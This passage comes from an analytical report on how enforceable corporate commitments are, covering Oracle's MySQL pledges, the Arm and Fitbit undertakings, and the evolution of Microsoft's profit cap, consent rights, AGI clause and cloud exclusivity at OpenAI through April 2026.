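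All ten pledges were due to end within five years of the sale. Michael Widenius, MySQL's co-creator, predicted on his blog Monty Says (2009) that after five years "the gloves are off". He wanted Oracle to attach permanent, irrevocable permissions to each version of the code. OpenLife.cc's *We scared Oracle a little* pointed out that MySQL had had only one major release in more than four years, so storage companies would hesitate to invest in products that Oracle could shut out after five years. It also noted that the advisory boards already existed in some form, so Oracle gave up nothing by making those pledges.

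Oracle seems to have kept to the wording of its pledge to improve the free edition of MySQL whenever it improved the paid one. The pledge only required that each edition get some improvements, though SitePoint took it to mean that both would get the same ones. In 2011 Oracle added several features to the paid edition alone, while continuing to improve the free one. Two years after Oracle made its pledges, 451 Research questioned whether they had mattered as much as people had expected, partly because Oracle was investing in its own storage engine, InnoDB.

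The pledges lapsed in January 2015, and little changed at first. Oracle released MySQL 8.0 in 2018 under the same open-source licence, but it sold HeatWave, a much faster engine for analysing data, only as a paid cloud service. In 2025 it reportedly laid off many of its MySQL engineers. The open-source licence probably restrained Oracle more than the pledges had. Oracle could not withdraw it from code already released, every user held it, and it did not expire. Widenius had used it to start MariaDB, a rival version that several Linux distributions adopted in place of MySQL. However, the licence does not oblige Oracle to keep developing the software, which would take a pledge or a contract.

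### What sunsets did to each promise

| Promise | Authority | Length | Checks | A year or more after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank on Arm, 2016 | UK Takeover Panel | Five years, to September 2021 | Reports to the Panel; Grant Thornton as supervisor | Arm had cut about 700 UK jobs but kept about 2,800, and its headquarters was still in Cambridge |
| Google on Fitbit, 2020 | European Commission | Ten years, to about January 2031 | Monitoring trustee; fines | Not yet expired |
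| Oracle on MySQL, 2009 | None with power to enforce; Oracle made the pledges to reassure the Commission | Five years, to January 2015 | Customers and critics | New versions stayed open source; Oracle kept some features for paying customers |
| Google on Nest, 2014 | None | No stated end | None | Google dropped the assurance after merging the businesses |

The Panel said in 2014 that it expected undertakings of more than five years to be very rare. A five-year limit suits a promise about jobs, because employees benefit from the period of work even if the promise then ends. It suits a promise about data less well. If the Fitbit commitments end in 2031, Google could begin to use health data for advertising, perhaps including data from years when users thought they were safe. The Commission can extend the commitments by up to ten years, according to China Daily's *European Commission clears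 acquisition of Fitbit by Google* (2020). This gives users some protection, because the Commission can reassess the market when the date arrives and does not have to negotiate the extra years with Google.

A five-year undertaking may be useless if it concerns a remote event. If Google had given a regulator such an undertaking in 2014, promising that an ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built, it would have expired in 2019 without ever applying.

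### Whether safety terms fit

On one view, regulators accept only commitments they can measure, so an undertaking cannot include a promise about safety or a company's mission. The Code's wording supports this, because an undertaking may not depend on the directors' judgement, and whether a company is developing AI "safely" does. HSF Kramer (2017), a law firm that advised the Panel on the Arm undertakings, described the regime as one for "specific, objective commitments" and expected bidders to use it rarely. SoftBank promised numbers of employees, but Arm's neutrality towards its customers remained an intention.

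The Fitbit commitments suggest that regulators can enforce a term if an outsider can check it, even if it contains no number. A trustee with access to Google's systems can find out, for example, whether Google is obeying the ban on using certain data for advertising. Some safety terms could work the same way. A developer could undertake that a named outside laboratory will test each model before release and publish the results within 30 days. DeepMind's ban on military work, as Hassabis described it, would have been fairly easy to check against a list of customers, but no authority was responsible for enforcing it. The Takeover Code could not have provided one, because it applies mainly to public companies and DeepMind was private.

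A company can more easily satisfy checkable terms without serving their purpose, as the "designated" headquarters in Cambridge shows. A developer could pay for every test and release the model whatever the result. The undertaking could prevent this by stating which results block a release, but nobody can write sensible criteria for models five years away. It could instead name an independent person to decide, which would still require judgement, but not that of the company's directors. Some authorities also have a broader remit than the Panel. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, for example, accepted safety terms from OpenAI that an accountant could not audit.

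The harder obstacle to bans on military use is the limit of each regulator's remit. The Commission could demand the Fitbit commitments because they concerned competition, but EU merger law would give it no ground for demanding a weapons ban. The Panel accepts only undertakings that bidders volunteer, and it says that a takeover's wider effects on the economy are a matter for government. Governments have broad powers over sales that affect national security, as Nvidia found. But a ministry that uses those powers is usually trying to secure technology for its own armed forces, so it would be poorly suited to enforcing a promise never to supply them.

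## Investor vetoes and funding conditions at OpenAI

An investor, unlike a regulator, can ask for any terms the developer will accept, and a developer that needs billions of dollars will accept many. Microsoft never had a vote on OpenAI's board, but from 2019 OpenAI could not change its structure without Microsoft's consent. In 2025, OpenAI needed that consent before it could collect money from SoftBank.

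Outsiders know these terms mostly through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose with Microsoft's help. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 case documents and cautioned that the exhibits are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his claims. Unpublished documents may include emails that would put Microsoft in a better light. Testimony from the spring 2026 trial is somewhat better evidence, because lawyers for both sides could question the witnesses.

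### Votes by the dollar

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2018 its leaders thought that developing AGI would cost about $10 billion. According to a court filing against Musk (OpenAI, 2025), the board responded by creating a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could share the profits up to a fixed limit. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and any profit above the limits went to the nonprofit.

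In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion. It received a commercial licence, exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and a consent right over what an internal OpenAI memo called "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. A Major Decision needed approval from a majority of the limited partners (investors who supply money but do not run the business), with votes weighted by how much each had contributed.

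Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the limited partners' total contributions, so in a vote on a merger it could pass or block the deal however the others voted. If its share was the $1 billion it had invested, the other limited partners had together put in about $176 million.

Other investors could have ended Microsoft's veto only by contributing more than Microsoft had. Instead, Microsoft supplied most of the later money as well. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, acknowledged at the trial that the company had at one point supplied 98 per cent of the for-profit's capital, according to GeekWire. Yet Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, had told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake. Both statements can be true, because employees and the nonprofit also had claims on the profits but had contributed little or no cash.

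Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. The veto could still have mattered, because OpenAI had little reason to submit a request it expected Microsoft to refuse. The two companies would settle their differences before OpenAI asked for formal consent.

Musk's lawyers argued that these approval rights amounted to control of OpenAI, which seems too strong. Microsoft could block the decisions on the list, but it could not choose OpenAI's research projects or its chief executive, and the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 without consulting it. The nonprofit kept the residual control right. But by 2025, OpenAI badly needed to make one of the decisions Microsoft could block. The trial did not settle the argument about control. The judge endorsed an advisory jury's finding that OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft were not liable, and Quartz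 (2026) reports that the deciding factor was Musk's delay in bringing his claims.

### How high the profit cap was

The profit cap was also a governance clause, since it limited how much investors could take out of the company. The nonprofit held this clause and would own every dollar above the cap. But the nonprofit also controlled the company that negotiated the caps, so it could agree to higher ones without an outsider's consent.

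The often-cited cap of 100 times an investor's money applied only to the first round. The post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would negotiate a cap with each partner and expected lower multiples in later rounds. The University of Michigan, an early investor, put in $20 million with a target of $2 billion, according to a trial exhibit that The Next Web describes. By 2021 Altman was saying that the cap was in "single digits".

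OpenAI called its first cap on investors' returns, 100 times the investment, "commensurate with the risks in front of us". The arithmetic partly supports this. Leaving aside the wait for the money, an investor with that cap breaks even on average if the chance of receiving the full amount is 1 per cent. The chance has to be 5 per cent with a cap of 20 times, and about 17 per cent with a cap of six times. Microsoft's executives were doubtful in the early years. In 2018 Harry Shum, who led its AI research, told colleagues that he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough.

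*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a brief in which Musk's lawyers set out Microsoft's caps. The table combines the lawyers' figures with GeekWire's account of the 2019 terms.

| Agreement | Investment | Cap | Most Microsoft could receive | What else Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion | Veto over Major Decisions; licence to one model; exclusive cloud rights |
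| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion | Licence to any model except AGI; up to 10 staff inside OpenAI; a share of revenue |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times, rising 20 per cent a year | $60 billion at first | 49 per cent of profits; wider licence, still excluding AGI; up to 20 staff inside OpenAI |
| Total | $13 billion | | $92 billion | |

The brief was an advocate's document, but its total matches a figure from Microsoft's own files. In January 2023 the company's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported the target when it came out in court.

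Most of the other figures in the record that look inconsistent with $92 billion measure something else. Heath's article gives $500 billion as the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion. In the brief, that figure comes from November 2018, when Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described OpenAI's new structure to chief executive Satya Nadella. Microsoft had not yet agreed to anything, so Scott was probably describing the limit for all investors. The brief puts Microsoft's own cap at 20 times its investment.

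A July 2019 email from Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, also fits the lower figure. She wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and so neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". A company worth $20 billion was then larger than roughly nine in ten listed companies, while only a handful in the world were worth $500 billion. Hood expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing, which the cap did not cover. According to Musk's lawyers, OpenAI left the 20-times figure out of its public announcement at Microsoft's request, so the public learned that investors' returns were capped but not how much OpenAI's largest investor could earn.

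The brief puts the total for all investors at $261 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, put it at $275 billion, including $6.08 billion for the nonprofit. Without that amount, his total is about $269 billion, which is still $8 billion more than the brief's. Neither side seems to have explained the difference.

### A cap that rose every year

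Microsoft's target was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. After *n* increases it would be

$92 billion × 1.2ⁿ.

At 20% growth a year, the target doubles in about 3.8 years. It would be about $110 billion after the first increase, $132 billion after the second, $159 billion after the third and $191 billion after the fourth. The agreement also adjusted the target for inflation, which would have made it grow faster. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the same point to Nadella in court.

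The increases made it doubtful that the cap would ever limit returns. The first increase would add $18.4 billion to what Microsoft could collect. Since Microsoft was entitled to 49 per cent of the profits, OpenAI would have needed about $38 billion of profit that year to stop the outstanding amount from growing. Its revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion. If the increase applied only to the $60 billion from the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would still have needed about $24 billion of profit. The nonprofit would get about 2 per cent until Microsoft and the other investors had collected their full targets.

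A fair argument for the increases is that a fixed sum loses value the longer an investor waits for it. To an investor who wants 20 per cent a year on a risky bet, $92 billion paid after ten years is worth about $15 billion at the start, slightly more than the $13 billion Microsoft put in. A fixed cap would have given Microsoft a strong reason to hurry OpenAI into making profits. Nadella defended the size of the target by pointing to the risk, telling Molo that he should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'"

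Schizer objected that the nonprofit paid for this protection, because every increase in the investors' targets came out of the money that would eventually go to it. The agreement valued the intellectual property that the nonprofit had contributed at $60.8 million and gave the nonprofit a target of 100 times that amount. The first investors received the same multiple, but Microsoft's target was still 15 times as large as the nonprofit's. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times as important.

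### Money in instalments

Microsoft also influenced OpenAI by supplying its money in stages. According to Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's board approved $2 billion in 2019, but the company committed only half of it, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". In February 2021, during negotiations over the second investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". He wanted them to be enthusiastic about investing soon.

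Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told staff they needed to reach it to secure Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI enlarged the team that took its products to market and built up its sales to businesses.

Murati's notes record Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said. Microsoft may have put the target less firmly, since a chief executive who wants his researchers to care about sales might find it useful to attribute the target to an investor. Nobody has published a contract containing the figure.

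OpenAI seems to have missed the target by a wide margin. Fortune (2023), citing documents it had seen, reported revenue of less than $30 million for 2022 and a loss of $540 million. Microsoft still invested the $10 billion in January 2023, because the success of ChatGPT, released two months earlier, had changed expectations. The condition nevertheless had a lasting effect on OpenAI, which had spent a year hiring and reorganising to meet it and did not undo those changes when the money arrived.

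Microsoft was also to pay the $10 billion in instalments over several years, according to a person familiar with the talks (Fortune, 2023). By November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft had reportedly delivered only a fraction of it, and it was unclear whether OpenAI could keep going without the rest.

OpenAI's venture capital investors, including Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, also wanted Altman back that weekend. They had no board seats either, and they had bought their shares through tender offers (Fortune, 2023), so their money had probably gone to existing shareholders. OpenAI was not expecting another instalment that they could withhold.

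### SoftBank's deadline and Microsoft's consent

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace the capped-profit partnership with a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have given up control under this plan. After protests from former staff and others, OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025, but Microsoft was still not persuaded. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Holds Out on OpenAI Nonprofit Plan* described the companies' relationship as frayed. Wetter testified that Microsoft's consent right over changes to OpenAI's structure covered the recapitalisation.

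Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a large financing round led by SoftBank, the Japanese group that had bought Arm. SoftBank's money depended on OpenAI completing the recapitalisation by the end of 2025, which OpenAI could not do without Microsoft's consent.

This put Microsoft in a strong position. If it withheld consent, OpenAI would lose the financing, while Microsoft would keep its licence and its claim on OpenAI's profits, which would rise by 20 per cent a year. SoftBank's deadline was presumably meant to push OpenAI to finish quickly, but it also helped Microsoft, because a refusal became more costly for OpenAI with every week that passed.

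Microsoft's leverage was limited because its claim had value only if OpenAI prospered, and OpenAI needed enormous sums to keep up with its rivals. SoftBank could also have extended the deadline, which was its own condition, and it evidently wanted to invest. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could be sure whether SoftBank would do so if Microsoft refused.

The parties then had to convert a claim with a dollar limit into a percentage of the company, which depended heavily on the company's value. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated that value at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion.

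A rough calculation with the 2023 targets shows why each side preferred its own bank's figure. At $177 billion, OpenAI was worth less than the $275 billion due to everyone before the nonprofit got any excess. If they had shared the whole value in proportion to their targets, Microsoft would have received about 33 per cent. At $353 billion, the company could have covered every target and had $78 billion left over for the nonprofit. Microsoft's $92 billion would have been 26 per cent of that value, or 31 per cent with the 20 per cent increase for 2025.

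On 11 September 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding that gave Microsoft a 32.5 per cent stake. This is near the top of the range, so Microsoft did well on the stake, but the range is narrow once the increase for 2025 is included, and the calculation leaves out people who invested after early 2023. Most of Microsoft's gain from consenting probably came from the commercial terms. OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, even if OpenAI developed AGI before then. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, judged that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions.

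The memorandum allowed 45 days to settle the final terms, and the deal closed after 47, on 28 October. SoftBank's round then diluted Microsoft's stake from 32.5 to 27 per cent, so the new shares made up about 17 per cent of the enlarged company. At the implied valuation of $500 billion, Microsoft's shares were worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested. The first term listed in OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2025) was Microsoft's support for the recapitalisation. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon.

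### What the nonprofit received for the cap

The recapitalisation removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, according to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony. The nonprofit gave up its claim on all returns above the investors' targets in exchange for shares, and it held 26 per cent of the company after the deal.

Whether this exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how fast OpenAI grew. If someone had bought OpenAI for $500 billion while the targets still totalled $275 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $231 billion under the old terms, compared with $130 billion for a 26 per cent stake. If all the targets had first risen by 20 per cent twice, they would have totalled $396 billion, and the nonprofit would have received only about $110 billion. The nonprofit was therefore better off with shares if the company grew slowly, but gave up a great deal if it grew fast. By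 May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that price, the old terms would have given the nonprofit roughly $460 billion after two increases, more than twice the value of a 26 per cent stake. These figures leave out later investors and possibly employees, whose claims would have reduced the nonprofit's share.

The best argument for the exchange is that OpenAI would never have reached an $852 billion valuation with the caps in place. Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's chairman, testified that the new structure could attract a broader range of investors, and SoftBank had made its money conditional on the change. If the argument is right, the nonprofit's old claim was to a large share of a company that could not have raised enough money to make that claim valuable. Nobody can test this, because OpenAI never tried to raise comparable sums on capped terms after 2024. To keep the caps, the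 nonprofit's board would also have had to find another source of money before SoftBank's deadline.

OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, under an arrangement separate from the profit cap. In May 2026 The Information reported that these payments would stop at $38 billion under the companies' latest agreement. The new limit benefits all of OpenAI's shareholders, including Microsoft, whereas profit above the old profit cap would have gone to the nonprofit alone.

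## The AGI clause and cloud exclusivity between Microsoft and OpenAI

Besides the profit cap on Microsoft's earnings from OpenAI, an AGI clause limited which technology Microsoft could earn money from. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had developed AGI, Microsoft would keep its rights to existing models but get none to the AGI or any later technology. In the same contracts, OpenAI promised to buy its computing only from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies loosened both terms during 2025 and traded away most of what remained on 27 April 2026.

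### The definition in the 2019 contract

For almost seven years, outsiders knew the clause only from announcements and leaks, until the 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

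OpenAI's 2018 charter uses nearly the same words as the contract, but in the plural, "highly autonomous systems", and the difference could have mattered in court. If OpenAI had sold one product that outperformed programmers, another that outperformed accountants, and so on through most of the economy, the products together might have satisfied the charter. But a judge who read the contract literally would have required a single system that could do most of the work.

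Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's 2019 explanation that it needed money for computing power but thought building a product would change its focus. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Investors would earn a capped return from ordinary AI, and the nonprofit would decide what to do with AGI. Willison also quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine that roughly described this plan, in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and says "bye".

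The nonprofit's board was responsible for deciding when AGI had arrived, and still was in September 2025 (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). No published account of the 2019 contract mentions a second opinion or an appeal. Microsoft could presumably have sued, and American courts generally expect a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith. A judge would probably have asked whether the directors honestly believed, on reasonable evidence, that they had AGI, or only wanted to escape a licence that had become expensive.

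Even that narrower question would have been hard to answer. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* lists some of the gaps: whether anyone can measure a system's performance before people use it in real jobs, what to do if legal or ethical objections slow its use, and how to value many kinds of work. The definition also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If it does, software that outperformed every lawyer and programmer might still not qualify until robots could nurse patients and mend pipes.

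According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. *The Windfall Clause* describes a board in the same position, which could promise hundreds of billions of dollars because it expected never to pay.

### The $100 billion test

Microsoft was more careful when it invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the new agreement added a test called "sufficient AGI". Willison relays a report that OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, about $100 billion. OpenAI did not need to have earned the money, but it needed evidence that a model could. It also needed Microsoft to agree that the evidence was good enough, which Microsoft could not unreasonably refuse to do.

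A court could have handled this test more easily than the original definition, because judges often hear experts argue about a business's future profits. But the court would have needed to know the period over which to count them. A model that could earn $5 billion a year would take 20 years to make $100 billion, and one that could earn $20 billion a year would take five. No published account gives a time limit, and it is unclear whether the threshold was fixed or rose each year with Microsoft's profit target. If it rose, the test would have become harder to meet each year.

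The $100 billion was close to Microsoft's own target of $92 billion, so Microsoft would lose access to new models only when it could expect to get all its money. That term makes sense for an investor but has little to do with whether a technology is too important for one company to exploit. If five laboratories each built a system that outperformed most workers, and then competed until none of them made much profit, none of those systems would be sufficient AGI under the 2023 test.

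In return, the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself. Otherwise, Microsoft could have used OpenAI's models, and what its own staff learned inside OpenAI, to build the system that the AGI clause withheld. OpenAI would have had trouble enforcing this restriction, because every leading laboratory trains larger and more general models, and it is hard to say when such work becomes the pursuit of AGI.

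### The quarrel of 2025

By 2025, AI had improved so much that the clause no longer seemed unlikely to take effect. Microsoft had built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models, and its access ran until 2030. The Information wrote that the only risk to that access was OpenAI's board declaring AGI.

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to the recapitalisation, and Microsoft could hold up SoftBank's money by refusing. But Microsoft also wanted to remove the risk that OpenAI would declare AGI, because it might then lose the next generation of models and would at least face a long lawsuit over them.

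"Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", an unpublished paper by OpenAI staff that sorted AI systems into stages, became part of the dispute. Press reports in June 2025 suggested that publishing it could complicate the talks with Microsoft. On a five-level scale there may be no single day when AGI arrives, so the paper would have made any declaration of AGI look arbitrary. And if OpenAI's researchers had placed its current models low on the scale, Microsoft's lawyers could have cited that ranking to challenge a declaration by the board.

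The two chief executives also disagreed about what AGI would look like. Reuters recounts that Nadella dismissed announcements of AGI as benchmark hacking and said the real test would be the world economy growing at 10 per cent. It normally grows at about 3 per cent, so by this standard OpenAI was far from being able to declare AGI. Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. The remark had no effect on the contract because it was not a declaration under the contract's terms.

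The memorandum the companies signed that September was non-binding, as Microsoft noted in the joint statement, so the old clause stayed in force until they signed the final agreement on 28 October.

### The expert panel

The October agreement still let OpenAI declare AGI, but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. More importantly, it extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Neither company explained what the guardrails would be or who would judge them.

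Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, were to last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Research also included models that OpenAI built only for research or for its own staff. So if OpenAI developed AGI and kept it for internal use, verification could have cut off Microsoft's rights to that model. Microsoft would keep the architecture, the weights (the numbers learned in training) and the code for running and adjusting the models it already had rights to.

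| Version | Who decided that AGI had arrived | Test | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Rights to AGI and later technology |
| 2023 | The board, with Microsoft's agreement | Also evidence that a model could earn about $100 billion in profit | Rights to later models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Not published | Its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research |
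| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

The companies did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them, what evidence they would see, or whether the $100 billion test still applied. The panel could reject a declaration that OpenAI made too early, which protected Microsoft, but as far as the published terms show, it could not declare AGI if OpenAI had not done so.

OpenAI had strong reasons to declare AGI early. It was paying Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, and these payments would end when the panel verified AGI. On 2025 revenue of a little over $20 billion, a successful declaration would have saved OpenAI more than $4 billion a year and ended Azure's remaining exclusivity. Microsoft would have had equally strong reasons to persuade the panel that the system was not AGI. Both companies would have put pressure on the panel's members over a question on which AI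 researchers disagree even without money at stake.

OpenAI also released Microsoft from the ban on pursuing AGI, alone or with others. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing power thresholds. OpenAI described these as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time, so they were unlikely to constrain Microsoft soon. Within two weeks, Microsoft announced a team to work on superintelligence under Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders.

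### OpenAI's promise to use only Azure

Before 2019 OpenAI moved between cloud companies. In 2016 it did its research on Amazon's cloud, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to documents GeekWire reviewed. It switched to Microsoft that year after Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing over three years. In 2017 it asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train software to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought the cost made this impossible, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, worried in 2018 that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon".

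The 2019 investment ended this freedom, as OpenAI announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned dossier that cites the judge's order, says each investment came with a joint development agreement giving Microsoft exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and build its supercomputers. If that is right, OpenAI renewed its commitment to exclusivity each time it took more money from Microsoft.

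Unlike most holders of governance clauses, Microsoft could hardly fail to notice a breach of exclusivity. It knew how much computing OpenAI bought from it and roughly how much OpenAI needed, and OpenAI could not secretly rent a data centre that large from someone else.

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power much as Hart's power plant depended on the mine next door for coal. In early 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Altman told Nadella that the service had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Exclusivity may not have caused the shortage, since no cloud company keeps that many spare chips, but OpenAI could not turn to Amazon or Google without Microsoft's permission.

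In January 2025 Microsoft replaced exclusivity over new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could negotiate with other suppliers but had to offer Microsoft the work before signing with them. This still limited competition, because rivals had less reason to bid if they might spend months planning a data centre only for Microsoft to take the contract. OpenAI nevertheless found partners, and by September it was working with Oracle on a large data centre in Abilene, Texas.

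After Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, it kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could sell other products on any cloud, and it could give American national security agencies API access on any cloud they chose. All other API customers had to use Azure, whether they bought access from Microsoft or from OpenAI.

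### Selling through Amazon

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round. Amazon was a large contributor, and part of its money reportedly depended on a stock market flotation or AGI. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing in their own agreement had changed (OpenAI, 2026). The definition of AGI and the process for determining it stayed the same, as did Microsoft's share of revenue, including revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds.

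The statement narrowed Azure's exclusivity to "stateless" APIs, which treat each request separately and keep no memory of earlier ones. OpenAI could therefore argue that a service that remembers a customer's earlier work could run on Amazon's cloud. But an AI agent that remembers its work still has to send requests to a model, and each one could count as stateless. The companies tried to deal with this by agreeing that any stateless calls arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon would run on Azure, and said that Frontier, OpenAI's product for running AI agents, would stay on Azure.

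The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI did not last long. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which draws on The Information, reports that the final renegotiation began because Microsoft feared OpenAI's plans to sell through Amazon would violate the Azure contract. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report, adds that Microsoft had considered legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon.

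Microsoft's case would have been much easier to try than a dispute over AGI. A judge would have needed to determine where the software ran and what "stateless" meant to the people who signed the contract. Microsoft might also have persuaded a court to halt the sales until trial, and even a small chance of that would have worried investors as OpenAI prepared to go public. Microsoft had reasons to settle too. As a large shareholder in OpenAI, it would have damaged its own investment by suing. The two companies were also co-defendants in the Musk trial, which opened on the day they announced the amendment.

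Altman and Nadella reportedly led the talks over several weeks. They had a deadline because Amazon's cloud division was holding an event in San Francisco the next day. Siegler, a technology commentator, thinks the whole purpose of the update was to let OpenAI offer its models there.

### Exclusivity for certainty

OpenAI (2026) set out the new terms on 27 April. OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took that phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reached the same conclusion. The expert panel ended along with the clause, six months after the companies had created the panel and,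 as far as outsiders know, before it had considered any declaration.

A person close to Microsoft told the Financial Times: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

The certainty of continued payments was worth a good deal to Microsoft, even with OpenAI's payments capped at $38 billion. (The Financial Times's source expected an annual limit, but OpenAI's phrase "total cap" fits a single sum better.) If Microsoft had thought there was a one-in-four chance that the panel would verify AGI after OpenAI had paid half of the $38 billion, removing the clause saved it an expected loss of about $4.75 billion. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20 per cent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

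OpenAI could now reach companies that keep their data with Amazon or Google and don't want to move it. Microsoft would take 20 per cent of what OpenAI earned from them until its payments reached the $38 billion cap, which would happen after $190 billion of revenue. If the count began in 2026, OpenAI's revenue would have to average $38 billion a year through 2030 to reach the cap, nearly twice its revenue in 2025. OpenAI evidently expected to grow at least that fast, since it asked for a cap.

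OpenAI was also allowed to stop sharing most of its confidential research with Microsoft. It told the Financial Times that it had set up a process to wind down transfers of frontier research, except for what Microsoft needed to sell products. In October, Microsoft had secured access to frontier research until 2030 or AGI.

Azure's remaining exclusivity is a promise that OpenAI's products will ship there first, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Taken literally, "and" would require Microsoft to be both unable and unwilling before OpenAI could launch a product elsewhere first. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, takes either condition to be enough, which is the more natural reading, though the contract itself may be clearer. The announcement also doesn't specify how long a product must be on Azure before it can go to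 Amazon. Foley notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google Cloud, so Microsoft was partly permitting what OpenAI had already arranged.

This is close to the robotics example, in which the founders sell their ban on weapons work to the owner for $3 billion and both gain. OpenAI held a clause that was supposed to benefit everyone by keeping AGI out of one company's hands. The clause's commercial value to OpenAI was that it might eventually let the company stop making payments and escape exclusivity. Microsoft offered to end exclusivity immediately. Neither company would bear any loss to the public from giving up the clause. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had bargained over the recapitalisation only six months earlier, but the April announcement mentions neither them nor the nonprofit.

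The public probably lost more from the October 2025 changes than from the removal of the clause in April. Before October, a valid AGI declaration would have denied Microsoft the AGI itself. Afterwards, Microsoft could use and sell the models until 2032 whatever the panel decided. By April, only commercial terms and research access still depended on AGI, and it is hard to see how people outside the two companies would have been better off if OpenAI had kept the 20 per cent.

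### Whether the clause protected anyone

Some people doubt that the clause ever protected the public. They think it was too vague to enforce and that OpenAI used it mainly to get better terms from Microsoft. Siegler describes it as giving OpenAI power over Microsoft. The history fits this view fairly well, since OpenAI never declared AGI and gave up the clause in stages, each time in a deal that got it something it needed.

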